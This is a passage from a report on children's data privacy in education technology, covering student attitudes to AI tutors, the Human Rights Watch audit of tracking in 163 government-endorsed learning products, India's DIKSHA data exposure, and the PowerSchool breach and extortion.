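Some 61% of the students found process-aware support mostly or completely acceptable, and only 8% found it unacceptable. If a tutor could detect that they were stuck, 52% wanted small hints first and more help as needed, while 24% wanted help only on request. Nearly three quarters wanted help when stuck midway through a problem, but only 23% wanted it when distracted. Attention tracking would therefore collect the data students least want to share to provide help that few of them want.

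Li and colleagues also fitted a regression model to see which opinions were associated with accepting proactive help. Students were more accepting if they thought the help would be useful or would adapt to them, and less accepting if they expected it to be annoying. Concern about autonomy had no clear separate effect. In some open-ended answers, students objected to help that invaded their privacy or monitored them too much.

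All three were boarding schools in one region, and the researchers warn against generalising to other countries or even to the rest of China. The students responded to descriptions of a tutor rather than a working one, so they might accept more tracking from software they found useful, or less once they had been tracked. The question also covered only what data a tutor may use, so a student who is happy for software to see her mistakes hasn't agreed that the supplier may keep them for five years or send them to another company.

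Even so, the results are a problem for any supplier that asks for consent to everything with a single "I agree" button. The totals suggest that about four students in ten were willing to share their steps but not their attention, and a single button can't record that difference. A maths tutor can also do a lot with the data that most students are willing to share. The basic learner model described earlier needs only right and wrong answers.

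### Whether skill matters more than defaults

There is a good case that digital skill makes little difference to privacy, because skilled people skip notices too. In an American experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped its privacy policy, and almost all missed a clause in the terms that required them to give their first-born child as payment.

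Digital skills do not seem to make children warier of AI. In most of the ten countries UNICEF surveyed, children's digital skills had no link to whether they worried about AI, but in all ten, more skilled children were more likely to have used it. Skilled children may therefore expose more data overall, because they have more conversations for a company to collect, even if they handle each one more carefully. The skills index relied on children rating their own abilities, so some who scored as skilled may only have been confident.

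Much of what happens to the data is also beyond any user's control. In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone examined five AI tools used in British classrooms: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. They found that all five shared children's data in ways that broke European-style data protection rules. A student who read every notice could keep personal details out of her messages, but she could not make the companies comply. If her school required the tool, she could not easily refuse to use it either. Consent forms that offer no way to decline create the same problem.

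Most of the children in the LSE interviews used free versions of chatbots, which LSE associates with weaker safeguards and extensive data harvesting. A student with strong digital skills who can't afford a subscription still gets the free version. Since poverty tends to go with both free accounts and limited digital experience, a simple comparison of students by skill level would wrongly attribute some of the harm from free versions to poor skills.

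Some students understand the privacy risks and share their data anyway. Manisha, a 16-year-old from India, told the LSE researchers that people place "an inordinate amount of trust" in technology companies, even with intimate photographs. "We've already crossed that barrier now," she said. More information about data collection probably wouldn't change what she does.

Digital skill still matters. A consumer chatbot is usually optional, and the student decides what to type into it, so someone who leaves out her surname and school reduces the damage from any later leak, whatever the company does. Skill probably matters most for what students disclose, somewhat for settings, and very little for what companies do with data they already hold. But a company that switches training off by default for all its free accounts protects every student, including those who have never opened the settings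 menu. Kenya's data protection regulator, the ODPC, argues similarly in its *Guidance Note for Processing Childrens Data* (2025) that organisations handling children's information bear more responsibility because children may not understand the consequences of sharing it.

### What privacy lessons achieve

Schools are well placed to teach these skills, but few seem to have started. Cetic.br's *Seven out of ten high school students use generative AI* (2025) reports that about 70% of Brazilian high school students who use the internet turn to generative AI for school research, while only 32% say their school has told them how to use it. That guidance may have covered cheating or writing good prompts but not privacy.

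Families can't easily fill the gap. In the other Brazilian survey, half of parents and guardians asked their children for advice on safe internet use, and 31% of young people said they helped their parents with online activities. These findings also suggest that lessons for students might reach parents.

Africa Digital Rights Hub's *Young people privacy and trust in Ghana* (2026) recommends raising awareness of children's privacy and how to protect it. It also recommends that officials address young people's concerns about online privacy in school. During Safer Internet Week in Kenya, an alliance trained 25 civil society partners in protecting children's data. Training adults may well be useful, but neither group tested whether its work changed students' behaviour.

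The better evidence on digital skills comes from Europe and is mixed. *Digital skills among children and youth*, which surveyed young people three times in six countries, found that different skills had different effects on their experience of online risks, and that more skill did not always mean less risk. The study followed skills as they developed and didn't test a privacy course, so it doesn't show whether a well-designed lesson works.

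Researchers could test privacy lessons fairly cheaply by randomly assigning classes to a short lesson on chatbots and checking a few months later how many students had switched off model training. They could also give every student the same homework worksheet, with a name and address printed on it, and count how many upload the whole page. Until someone runs such a trial in a low-resource setting, a ministry that buys privacy lessons instead of negotiating better defaults is choosing the less certain option.

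## An audit of 163 learning products endorsed by governments

During the Covid-19 school closures, many students had to use software chosen by a ministry or school because their lessons took place inside it. A student who dislikes ChatGPT's terms, by contrast, can usually stop using it. *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022), an investigation by the international campaign group Human Rights Watch, examined 163 products that 49 governments recommended during the closures. The products range from Khan Academy to national broadcasters' lesson sites, and include general software such as Zoom and WhatsApp.

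In technical evidence released in July 2022, Human Rights Watch reported that 145 of the 163 products (89%) monitored children or were able to. Its original press release that May, *Governments Harm Children's Rights in Online Learning*, had given 146 of 164. The group later dropped one product because it was unclear whether the government had recommended it for children, and corrected details about several others, including Microsoft Teams and Minecraft: Education Edition.

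### How the investigators tested the products

The investigators started with 68 of the world's most populous countries and kept the 49 that had used online learning. Where a ministry recommended a long list of products, they picked at most ten at random. The final set had 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 products available as both, which gave them 73 Android apps and 124 websites to test. They chose Android because most cheap phones run it.

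The audit analyzed the code of all 73 apps to see what data each could collect. Esther Onfroy, a security specialist, also ran eight of the apps and recorded what data left the phone and where it went. Four children in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey helped by using an app on their own phones for a day.

For the websites, the investigators used Blacklight, a free tool from the news outlet The Markup. It opens a page as a visitor would and logs which trackers load and which companies receive data. They made each visit appear to come from the country whose government had recommended the site, since early tests showed that a site's tracking could change with the visitor's apparent location, often seemingly because of local data protection law. Finally, they compared their findings with each product's privacy policy. The main tests ran from March to August 2021, with further checks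 that November.

Human Rights Watch would not pose as a real student, so it tested only the pages before the login on sites that required proof of enrolment. The South Korean broadcaster EBS objected to this approach. Its home page had 24 ad trackers that sent data to 15 companies, but EBS said its separate online classroom shared nothing with outsiders. Human Rights Watch had not tested the classroom because it required a student login.

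### How the trackers work

An advertising identifier is a string of letters and digits that Android assigns to a phone and gives to every app that requests it. If a maths app and a shopping app both send it to one company, that company can tell that the same phone ran both, even without the owner's name. Owners can reset the string, which should break the link. But some apps also read a number built into the hardware, such as the IMEI that networks use to trace stolen phones, and a company with both identifiers can connect the new string to the old one. Nine of the audited apps appeared able to do this, which Google's rules forbid for advertising.

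A software development kit (SDK) is a package of ready-made code from another company. A developer who wants a "log in with Facebook" button or automatic crash reports can add a kit instead of writing the code. The kit runs inside the app with the app's permissions, so if a parent lets the app use the phone's location, the kit can read the location too. It can also send data directly to its maker. Many kits have ordinary technical uses. The most common were Google's analytics kit, in 56 apps, and its crash-reporting kit, in 40. Seventeen apps contained a Google kit made specifically for advertising.

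Tracking cookies do a similar job on websites. A lesson page includes code from an outside company, so the student's browser contacts that company's server as the page loads. The server sends back an identifying number, which the browser stores in a small file. If the student later opens a football site with the same company's code, the browser sends the number back, and the company can link the two visits. Websites can also report visits through scripts or invisible one-pixel images.

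Canvas fingerprinting tracks a device without storing a file on it. A script makes the browser draw hidden text and shapes, which each device renders slightly differently. The script turns the drawing into a number that identifies the device on later visits, even if the student has deleted her cookies. Companies also use fingerprinting to detect fraud, and on the Italian site WeSchool the script came from Stripe, a payments company. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish why any of the sites used the technique, but none of them disclosed it.

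A session recorder logs mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing, and sends them to an outside company that can replay the session. Key logging captures what people type into a form, even if they never submit the form. On Stoodi, a Brazilian learning site, key logging sent a child's name to the advertising company Ve Global as she typed it. Ve Global said Stoodi was a former client, confirmed that its own code was still active on the site and disabled it.

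| Technique | Products | What the tests established |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising identifier | 41 of 73 apps | The app's code could read it |
| SDKs from other companies | 66 of 73 apps | The app contained the code |
| Ad-tracking scripts and images | 112 of 124 websites | The site sent data to another company |
| Third-party cookies | 66 of 124 websites | The site placed cookies in the browser |
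| Canvas fingerprinting | 8 of 124 websites | The site ran a fingerprinting script |
| Session recording | 23 of 124 websites | The site ran a recorder |
| Key logging | 16 of 124 websites | The site captured and sent typed text |

For both session recording and key logging, the published list has one site fewer than the stated total, so each count may be off by one.

### Capacity and observed transmission

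The 89% figure combines products that the investigators observed sending data with products that were able to collect it. The website tests recorded actual traffic. Most of the app tests examined only code, and some of that code may never run. For example, 21 apps could collect a phone's precise location and 18 could read its contacts, but this doesn't show that they did.

Cisco said its video-meeting app Webex did not collect advertising identifiers and that it had switched off data collection in the Google kits the investigators found. Zoom said it didn't use Google's analytics kit. Human Rights Watch replied that the kit was still in the version of Zoom it had downloaded. Zoom and Human Rights Watch could both be right, since a developer can leave a kit in an app without using it.

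The website results alone show that tracking was common. Of the 163 products, 112 had a website that sent data to outside companies through ad trackers, so at least 69% transmitted data during the tests. This figure doesn't depend on what unused app code might do.

The estimates of how many people the apps affected are much weaker, because they add up installations worldwide, including those of general apps such as Facebook. For the 41 apps that could read advertising identifiers, the total is 6.24 billion users, more than the number of people online in 2021. Including only apps made for children gives 86.9 million, but this figure still counts installations rather than students.

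### From a lesson in Pakistan to Facebook

Pakistan's federal education ministry recommended MUSE, an app that offers video lessons for kindergarten to grade 5. In April 2020 a Pakistani newspaper reported that almost 120,000 students in more than 1,000 schools were using it.

Onfroy's tests showed that as soon as someone installed MUSE, before a child had opened it, the app sent the phone's advertising identifier and other details of the phone to a Facebook server. Once a lesson began, Facebook's kits logged what the child did in the app and sent the log with the same identifier and a second one. This happened whether or not the child had a Facebook account. The app sent more data about children to Facebook and Google than to its own supplier.

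Facebook's systems can match such identifiers to people's accounts and use them to target advertising. In the wider advertising market, companies use profiles built from this kind of data to decide how much to bid to show someone an advert, in auctions that take less than a tenth of a second. The investigators saw the data reach Facebook, but they couldn't see whether Facebook matched this child's identifier or used it in an auction.

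MUSE said it did not believe it had collected data specific to children. It said the Google and Facebook kits measured overall use and shared nothing about particular users. That is hard to reconcile with the advertising identifier in the traffic, since such identifiers are designed to single out one phone.

Meta, which owns Facebook, didn't say whether it received data from MUSE. It said that it doesn't use data from other companies' apps to personalise adverts for under-18s, and that children under 13 have no authorised account it could connect such data to. But a six-year-old in Pakistan is probably using a parent's phone. If so, the identifier may match the parent's account, where Meta's limits for under-18s wouldn't apply.

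### Advertising to students

The privacy policies of only 35 of the 163 products disclosed the use of data for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on a person's past activity. Of these 35 products, 23 were intended mainly for children. The policy of Rumah Belajar, the Indonesian education ministry's own platform, allowed it to advertise to students on other websites after they had visited the platform. Onfroy found in tests that Rumah Belajar sent advertising identifiers to Google and Facebook.

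A privacy policy can also be wrong about what a product shares. Ruangguru, a commercial app that Indonesia recommended, told users that it gave advertisers only aggregated information, with nothing about identifiable people. In the tests, it sent advertising identifiers to Facebook and to AppsFlyer, a company that measures how well adverts perform. AppsFlyer said it doesn't sell data or build profiles for targeting.

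A price list provides some of the clearest evidence of a supplier profiting from students. Kazakhstan's education ministry recommended Daryn Online, a learning site, on 20 March 2020, and phone companies let students use it without paying for data. It gained 1.5 million users within days. By 1 April its founder was offering advertisers a banner on the login page for about $164 a day, or a notification to 800,000 phones for about $2,112, roughly a quarter of a cent per phone. This advertising didn't require profiling students, only an audience that had to go through the login page to reach its lessons.

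Most of the products are free for governments, which appeals to ministries with little money. Suppliers of free products have to find income elsewhere, and one possible source is students' attention and data.

### The Canadian broadcaster's denial

Quebec's education ministry recommended CBC Kids, the children's site of Canada's public broadcaster. Human Rights Watch found 29 ad trackers on it that sent data to 18 companies, and 15 third-party cookies that sent data to nine. The page that explained to children how to manage cookies also contained trackers.

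CBC replied in April 2022 that the children's section carried no adverts and that it prohibited targeting. It confirmed only 13 trackers. It said eight of these supported performance, functionality and safety, and four, belonging to Facebook, Oracle, Lotame and Neustar, were inactive. It said the rest were Google's and mainly measured performance, but it had found one Google cookie that it planned to check.

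Human Rights Watch answered that it had recorded all 29 trackers sending data in real time, including those CBC called inactive. Some of the data went to DoubleClick, Google's advertising service. The investigators couldn't confirm that the eight trackers CBC defended were there to make the site work.

The recordings are good evidence that data left the site in 2021. They don't contradict CBC's claim that the site has no adverts, since a site can supply data for advertising elsewhere without showing adverts itself. CBC may also have switched off some trackers between the tests and its reply.

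By the day before publication, 48 of the 95 education companies that Human Rights Watch contacted had replied, as had ten of the 49 governments.

### Poorer countries and government products

The published data allow a rough comparison between richer and poorer countries. Human Rights Watch lists the website tests by country, except for seven products it labels global. There are 50 other sites in high-income places and 67 elsewhere, based on the World Bank's 2021 income categories and including three sites that the investigators tested by hand. Ten of the 50 had no third-party ad trackers, compared with two of the 67.

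One of those two is doubtful because Burkina Faso's Faso e-Educ@tion appears both on the list of sites without such trackers and on a list of government products that sent data to advertising companies. The investigators didn't choose their sample for this comparison, and some countries contributed far more sites than others. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that students in poorer countries were less likely to get a tracker-free site.

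However, the heaviest tracking was in rich countries. Z-kai, a Japanese site, had 54 ad trackers, followed by CBC Kids with 29 and EBS with 24. Advertisers may pay more to reach wealthier families.

Whether a government or a company built the product made little difference. Of 65 products that governments built or financed, 56 (86%) sent data to advertising companies. Subtracting these from the overall totals leaves 98 commercial products, of which 89 (91%) monitored children or could do so. Nine governments, including those of Ghana, Sri Lanka and Iraq, had built apps that could read advertising identifiers. One of these apps was India's DIKSHA.

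Government products can be harder to refuse, though. In Iran, a teacher said that her principal would mark her absent if she did not install Shad, the education ministry's app, and that students' marks wouldn't count without it. Shad could collect a child's precise location and contacts. Iran and 13 other countries in the investigation had no data protection law, and 22 government products had no privacy policy.

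### Products without trackers

Of the 18 products that did not monitor children, nine came from governments and nine from companies. They show that a learning product can work without sending students' data to advertisers. One of them, Morocco's TelmideTICE, had an app with no outside SDKs. Morocco was the only country in the study whose government had endorsed no product that put children's rights at risk. African Storybook, an app that South Africa recommended, also contained no outside SDKs, but Human Rights Watch does not include its supplier among the companies it credits with fully protecting users.

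Adaptive teaching doesn't require advertising code. Leaving trackers out does have some cost, because a small supplier that does without Google's free crash reports has to build its own crash-reporting tool or pay for an alternative.

### AI tutors and later audits

The tests ended a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show what today's AI tutors collect. Some of the methods would also miss the most sensitive data. Blacklight checks a browser for traffic to known tracking companies, so it wouldn't detect a prompt that a tutor's server sends to a model provider. A tutor inside WhatsApp, such as Rori, has no app of its own to take apart. Neither kind of test can show how long a supplier keeps conversations or whether it trains models on them.

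The tracking techniques could still matter for AI tutors. If a tutor's website used a session recorder that captured the chat box, an outside company could receive text that a student typed and then deleted. For example, a student might type that her mother is ill, then delete that and send only a question about fractions.

Human Rights Watch later checked Brazilian learning sites again. Eurasia Review's *Brazil*, a republished account of that check, reports that five sites still used particularly intrusive tracking and that DragonLearn, a site from the original study, had gone offline. Human Rights Watch also found session recording on Escola Mais, which the original investigation had not listed as using it. Results from 2021 may therefore not reflect what a site does now.

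A search found no repeat of the 49-country investigation in 2025 or 2026, and no comparable traffic tests of AI tutors in poorer countries. The closest recent work includes Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone's audit of five generative AI tools in British classrooms. *We'll Fix It Later* (2026) examines the privacy policies, not the data traffic, of 48 platforms in the United States and India, three of them built around AI.

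Teachers' suspicions cannot replace such tests. In *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026), a survey about apps that educators use without official approval, 62 participants suspected that apps they used sold or shared data, and five of them named ChatGPT. Thirty-eight did not trust the technical ability of at least one app's developers to protect data, yet ten of these kept using such an app and had their students register with it.

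A ministry could start testing AI tutors with little money. The methods used in the 2021 audit were free, yet Human Rights Watch found no government that had run a technical privacy test on the products it recommended during the pandemic. New South Wales had assessed two of its three products, but relied on questionnaires that the companies filled in. Scanning a tutor's website takes a computer and someone who can interpret the results. To check what the supplier sends to its model provider, the ministry would also need a contract that lets it inspect the supplier's servers.

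## India's DIKSHA platform and its exposed student records

India's national platform for school education, DIKSHA (Digital Infrastructure for Knowledge Sharing), was one of the government products in the Human Rights Watch audit. In January 2023, WIRED reported that one of DIKSHA's servers had left the records of nearly 600,000 students and more than a million teachers open to anyone. The education ministry has since added adaptive lessons and an AI chatbot, which need far more data about each student than a library of videos and textbooks does.

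### Who runs DIKSHA

DIKSHA launched in 2017 and offers free lessons, textbooks and practice questions for every school year. QR codes in printed textbooks open matching videos and exercises. States and exam boards publish their own material on the platform in their own languages. PIB's *DIKSHA* (2026), a factsheet from the government's press office, reports 22.5 million registered users in June 2026, about 300,000 of them active each day. Oracle (2023), which hosts the platform, said DIKSHA serves 200 million students. That figure can't be a count of accounts, but students can also open lessons without registering.

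The National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), a government body that advises on school education, maintains DIKSHA through its technology institute, CIET. Several other organisations have handled the technical work. EkStep, the non-profit mentioned earlier for its small language models, supported the platform for years. CIET-NCERT's *Newsletter October December 2022* (2022) reports a move to cloud services run by Digital India Corporation, a body under the electronics and IT ministry. Oracle announced its own contract in August 2023. Digital India Corporation's *RFP for Selection of Agency for Technical Administration of DIKSHA Platform* (2025) invited outside agencies to bid for the technical work. The ministry and NCERT decide the platform's purpose, so they appear to be the controller and the other organisations appear to be processors, but in 2023 they disagreed about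 who was responsible for what.

During the pandemic, DIKSHA became the government's main way of delivering online lessons to students in grades 1 to 12. According to Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government App Exposed Children’s Personal Data* (2023), many children had no other means of education while schools were closed. Some states set teachers quotas for how many students had to download the app. Outlook India's *Personal Data Of Millions Of Teachers, Students Being Breached* names Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, as one of them. A parent there who disliked the app's privacy policy would have had to give up the lessons.

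### What was on the server

The records were on a Microsoft Azure cloud server that was left unprotected for more than a year. Human Rights Watch examined the data and spoke to Nathaniel Fried, co-founder of Anduin, the software company that found the exposure. The data covered people from every Indian state and ran from March 2020 to December 2022.

For students, the files gave:

- full name and school
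- state, district and block (a subdivision of a district)
- test scores, course enrolments and progress
- partly masked phone numbers and email addresses

Teachers' names, phone numbers and email addresses appeared in full. Candid.Technology's *Diksha app exposes data of over 16L Indian teachers and students* reports that the data came from two of the thousands of files on the server, so the number of people affected may be higher.

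Masking a phone number blanks out some of its digits, so a stranger can't phone the child directly from the file. But her full name and school appear beside the number and still identify her, so someone could wait at the school gate and call her by name. Someone with a list of numbers from another leak could also use the remaining digits to confirm which one belonged to her family.

The teachers' file made this worse. The CyberWire reports that it covered teachers at hundreds of thousands of schools. If it named each teacher's school, a stranger could match the two files, call the girl's teacher and pose as an official by quoting the girl's test score. NCERT could have prevented most of this by replacing students' names with random codes and leaving out their schools, since officials don't need names or schools to compare scores between districts.

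The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned of fraud and identity theft, since people seldom change their phone numbers or email addresses. None of these reports describes harm to a child, but a family that received a fraudulent call would have had little chance of tracing it to DIKSHA.

### Warnings before the story broke

According to Privacy International's *App flaw exposes data of millions of Indian students and teachers*, Google had indexed more than 100 files from the server as early as 2018. Google's software had fetched the files and listed them in its search results, so people could come across them without hacking. These files can't have contained the pandemic records, which begin two years later, and some may have been lesson material meant for the public. Even so, the listings were a sign that outsiders could read the server.

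The CyberWire reports that the researcher who detected the leak tried to alert the education ministry and got no response. Human Rights Watch had also written to the ministry in March, May and July 2022 about the app's handling of children's data and received no reply. That November, Karti Chidambaram, an opposition member of parliament, complained to the education minister about the lack of oversight. These letters were not about the server, but a proper investigation of the app might have led officials to it.

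The way DIKSHA receives security reports may be a weakness. In DIKSHA's *Terms of Use*, which include its privacy policy, NCERT gives a single email address for general queries, privacy complaints, requests to remove content and reports of unauthorised access. A warning about an open server would arrive in the same inbox as a question about a missing certificate. A separate address for security reports, with someone responsible for answering it, would cost very little.

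### The audit and its missing results

In late February 2023, the government announced an outside security audit and promised to protect users' data better. Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government Moves to Remedy Its Violation of Children’s Privacy* (2023) quotes Amarendra Behera, CIET's joint director, as saying that EkStep was "managing the technical operations" of the app. He said his agency had asked EkStep to ensure that users' data were stored securely. EkStep denied operating DIKSHA, saying that it had supported the platform and that the education ministry was responsible for security and data policies.

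CIET-NCERT invited bids for the audit from firms approved by CERT-In, the government's computer security agency. The job covered the DIKSHA website, the mobile app and the website of a national education dashboard. The leak came from a storage server, so the audit could address its source only if the auditors also checked where DIKSHA kept its files.

A search found no published results. One reason to keep some findings private is that a list of unfixed weaknesses helps attackers. But the ministry could safely have published how long each file was exposed, whether anyone else had downloaded it and whether NCERT had told the people in it. Families would need these facts to judge their own risk.

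DIKSHA's release notes for version 5.3.0 list a resolved issue from a "Mobile App Security Check" and a new option for deleting accounts. These changes suggest some repair, though the check was not necessarily part of the promised audit.

The Internet Freedom Foundation also wrote to the National Commission for Protection of Child Rights on 15 February 2023, asking it to open an inquiry, devise remedies and write data protection guidelines for schools. The Leaflet's *Serious allegations emerge against Diksha app for breach of personal data* describes the letter. India had no general data protection law in force at the time, so the foundation had no data protection regulator to complain to.

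### What the app could collect and what it sent

Human Rights Watch's 2022 audit had also found two problems in the app itself. The first was code that could obtain a phone's precise position, the time of that reading and the phone's last known position. DIKSHA's privacy policy mentioned only a single use of the phone's internet address to work out the user's state, city and district.

Human Rights Watch's original report stated that DIKSHA "collects" precise location. Human Rights Watch's *India Data Protection Bill Fosters State Surveillance* (2022) more carefully states that the app "had the capacity to collect" it. The ministry denied collecting precise location but never explained why the app had code for it. As in the dispute over Zoom, the code may never have run.

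For the second finding, the investigators ran the DIKSHA app and recorded it sending the phone's advertising identifier to Google. The app contained Google's analytics and crash-reporting kits. Human Rights Watch concluded that the sharing appeared to be for advertising. The ministry denied using data for advertising or other commercial purposes, but didn't explain why the app sent an identifier designed for advertising. As with MUSE and Facebook, the test can't show what Google did with the identifier.

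These problems were separate from the open server, so locking the server to hide student records would not have stopped the app from contacting Google. That would have required removing Google's kits.

Later versions of the app may ask for location more openly. DIKSHA's release notes for version 5.4.0 list a 60-day pop-up to "capture location details correctly" from logged-in users. The pop-up probably asks for state and district, which DIKSHA's profiles use, rather than GPS location. The profiles also have optional fields for block and school, the same details that made students easy to identify in the leaked files.

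### The adaptive loop in DIKSHA 2.0

The education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched DIKSHA 2.0 on 1 September 2025. The Ministry of Education's *Union Education Minister Shri Dharmendra Pradhan addresses NCERT’s 65th Foundation Day* (2025) lists structured lessons, adaptive assessments, a read-aloud tool and translation of text files in 12 Indian languages as features. The adaptive courses cover science and mathematics in Classes 9 and 10, according to CIET-NCERT's undated presentation *Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL)*.

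To build a course, CIET's staff break each chapter into learning outcomes and link them to related concepts from as far back as Class 6. They match sections of video to each outcome and use generative AI to write questions at three levels of difficulty, which people then check. The course runs in a loop. The steps below are CIET's, and the last column lists the data each would normally need or produce.

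| Step | What happens | Student data |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | The student takes a test before the lessons | Answers linked to particular learning outcomes |
| Customised path | The software chooses material for her | Inferred strengths and gaps |
| Adaptive delivery | She works through it at her own pace | Time, progress and further answers |
| Teacher intervention | Her teacher sees where she needs help | A record the teacher can connect to her |
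| Continuous loop | The cycle starts again | A growing history of earlier estimates |

A Class 9 student might keep getting equations wrong because she never understood fractions. The software could use the links to earlier classes to find this gap and play her a short Class 6 explanation, which a teacher with fifty students might never have time to do. It would also create a record that a fifteen-year-old is three years behind in part of her maths. CIET's presentation does not explain how the software calculates mastery, how reliable that estimate must be before the software changes a student's path, or how a student could challenge the result.

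The loop also weakens one of DIKSHA's better protections, which is that a child can open ordinary lessons as a guest, without giving a name. The platform can still record a guest's answers and scores, but it links them to a device. Joining a course requires an account, and a teacher needs to know who a student is to help them. The account could still use a nickname known only to the school.

In its presentation, CIET promises large benefits, including much lower dropout rates, but cites no trial. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked whether independent studies had measured DIKSHA's effect on learning. The Ministry of Education's reply, *Evaluation of DIKSHA Platform on Learning Outcome* (2025), reported 5.6 billion learning sessions but named no such study. The Andhra Pradesh trial described earlier shows that adaptive software can work in Indian schools, but it tested a different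 product.

### The chatbot and the privacy policy

DIKSHA also has an AI chatbot called "Ask DIKSHA". CIET-NCERT's brochure *Digital Infrastructure for Knowledge Sharing* lists it alongside AI video search and a link to DigiLocker, the government's store for personal documents. The chatbot adds what students type, including anything they confide, to the platform's records. The brochure does not identify the company behind the language model or explain who can read the conversations.

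As of April 2025, DIKSHA's privacy policy contains some real safeguards. NCERT rules out selling data or using them for advertising. It stores data on Oracle servers in India, encrypts contact details and binds contractors to confidentiality. Administrators can see a registered user's name together with usage data only if the user explicitly consents. When someone under 18 registers, DIKSHA asks for a parent's or guardian's email address or phone number, though the policy describes no check that the contact details belong to a parent or guardian.

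Other parts of the same policy undercut these protections. An early section limits personally identifiable information to names, contact details and a few optional items, such as the user's school. A later one adds gender, photographs, webcam recordings, inferred behaviour and possibly the user's Aadhaar (national identity) number. NCERT also reserves the right to link users' data with data from outside providers. Some of this may be standard wording meant for the many teachers who train on DIKSHA, but NCERT has not limited it to them.

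NCERT sets no fixed retention period, and it may keep some data after a user deletes her account. It also disclaims liability for any loss from using DIKSHA. A student whose records leaked again could complain to the shared inbox, but the terms offer her no compensation. It is unclear whether the disclaimer would survive a claim under India's new data protection law.

NCERT had set itself a stricter standard. A draft technical note by DIKSHA (2022), dated 23 December 2022, sets out principles from the government's framework for digital education. They call for minimal data collection, clear consent from parents and protection of children against tracking and labelling, and they discourage sweeping, generalised consent. Yet under the privacy policy, anyone who uses DIKSHA thereby consents to its data collection. The note, dated a month before WIRED published its story, also describes strong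 security as part of every component of the platform.

CIET has also run training on these subjects. CIET-NCERT's *Data Privacy & Protection* describes a programme that teaches participants how data are collected and stored and how to protect them. This could help teachers who share passwords or leave class lists on public computers, but it would not help them notice an open server that NCERT's own contractors had missed.

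### The Bharat EduAI Stack

In February 2026 the government announced the Bharat EduAI Stack, a set of shared components that other organisations can use to build AI tools for education. The Ministry of Education's *Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave 2026 kicks off at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) describes it as open and interoperable, meaning different products can exchange information through common standards. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Bets on Digital Public Infrastructure Model for Education AI*, Bodhan AI, a new centre at the engineering institute IIT Madras, will develop the stack for states and private firms to use.

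The Stack is at an early stage, and the announcement does not specify what student data it will use, but its purpose suggests some of what it will need. For one supplier's adaptive course to continue where another's stopped, both must recognise the same student and use a common list of learning outcomes. Voice-based tutors need recordings of children speaking. The Ministry of Education's *Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave 2026 concludes with shared resolve* (2026) reports that speakers at the end of the same conference described dashboards that support decisions in real time and systems that join up data on students, teachers and schools.

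In these announcements, ministers called for AI that is responsible, ethical, secure and accountable, but gave no rules on parental consent, how long suppliers may keep data or which officials may see a child's record. Such rules may follow, but they would be easier to build in before private firms connect their products.

In a separate, more specific government proposal, Digital India Corporation is seeking a private partner for an AI learning platform with adaptive assessments, voice tutors and a "unified education data lake", a large shared store of data from different sources. The platform would also support "predictive governance analytics", which could include forecasting which students will drop out. The corporation would own all the data, and the partner would have to comply with India's data protection law. The proposal's description of the platform doesn't mention a link to DIKSHA.

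Public ownership would stop the partner from treating students' records as its own property, but the partner would still run the system and probably need access to much of the data. The ministry owned DIKSHA in 2022, but its ownership did not settle who was supposed to check the server. A contract could name the organisation responsible for access settings, give it a deadline for answering security warnings and require it to tell families about a leak.

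A well-funded national team can probably protect data better than a small district office, but one mistake with a shared national store could expose students across the country. DIKSHA's technical note describes an alternative in which states keep teachers' records and districts, municipalities or wards may keep students' records, each holding as little data as possible. A leak from one district would then expose only that district's children.

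## Breaches at school software suppliers and why protection is postponed

Many schools store their records with a private supplier instead of a government platform such as DIKSHA, and a large supplier may hold data for thousands of schools. The American company PowerSchool sells a student information system, the database where a school keeps details such as enrolment, contacts and attendance. US schools use this system more than any other, according to *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025). In December 2024 an intruder used one stolen login to copy tens of millions of records from it.

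### How the intruder got into PowerSchool

PowerSchool's customer support portal, PowerSource, had a function called "Maintenance Access" that led into the student information system. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated the breach and gives the timeline in its *Interim Fact Sheet for PowerSchool Group LLC* (2025). The intruder first used Maintenance Access on 19 December and was last active early on 28 December. PowerSchool disabled the account the intruder had used about 30 hours later.

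A stolen password was enough to get in. The law firm Proskauer attributes the breach to a lack of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. That requirement would probably have stopped anyone who had only the password.

PowerSchool had not ignored security. It already ran CrowdStrike's monitoring software and paid for a round-the-clock service that hunts for intruders. But CrowdStrike found no malware and no sign that the intruder had gone deeper than the web interface. To the monitoring software, someone with a valid account who uses a normal web page can look much like a support engineer at work. (CrowdStrike had an interest in this account of events, since its own product had missed the theft.)

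According to SecurityWeek, a later CrowdStrike report found that someone had also used the same credentials to enter the portal between 16 August and 17 September 2024. PowerSchool did not notice this earlier access and learned of the theft only when the attacker wrote to demand money.

The stolen data went to a server in Ukraine. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) reports that the attacker threatened to leak names, home addresses, dates of birth, medical information, Social Security numbers (US national identifiers used by banks and employers), passwords and details of parents. The threats covered more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and many of the records probably lacked some of these fields.

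### The ransom and the second round of extortion

The attacker demanded about $2.85 million in bitcoin. PowerSchool paid a ransom and said it had received "reasonable assurances" that the data were gone, the security news site teiss reports. The main assurance was a video that supposedly showed the hackers deleting their only copy. The video proves very little, because they could have copied the data before filming.

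According to TechTarget, schools in Canada and North Carolina received new extortion emails in May 2025. The emails contained samples of the stolen data, so somebody had kept a copy. The schools had no part in the first negotiation but now had to decide how to respond to a new demand.

Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former university student from Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to the attack and to extorting a telecommunications company. Prosecutors did not name PowerSchool, but it confirmed to Global News that Lane was behind its breach. When the telecommunications company asked whether paying would end the threat, Lane answered, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now."

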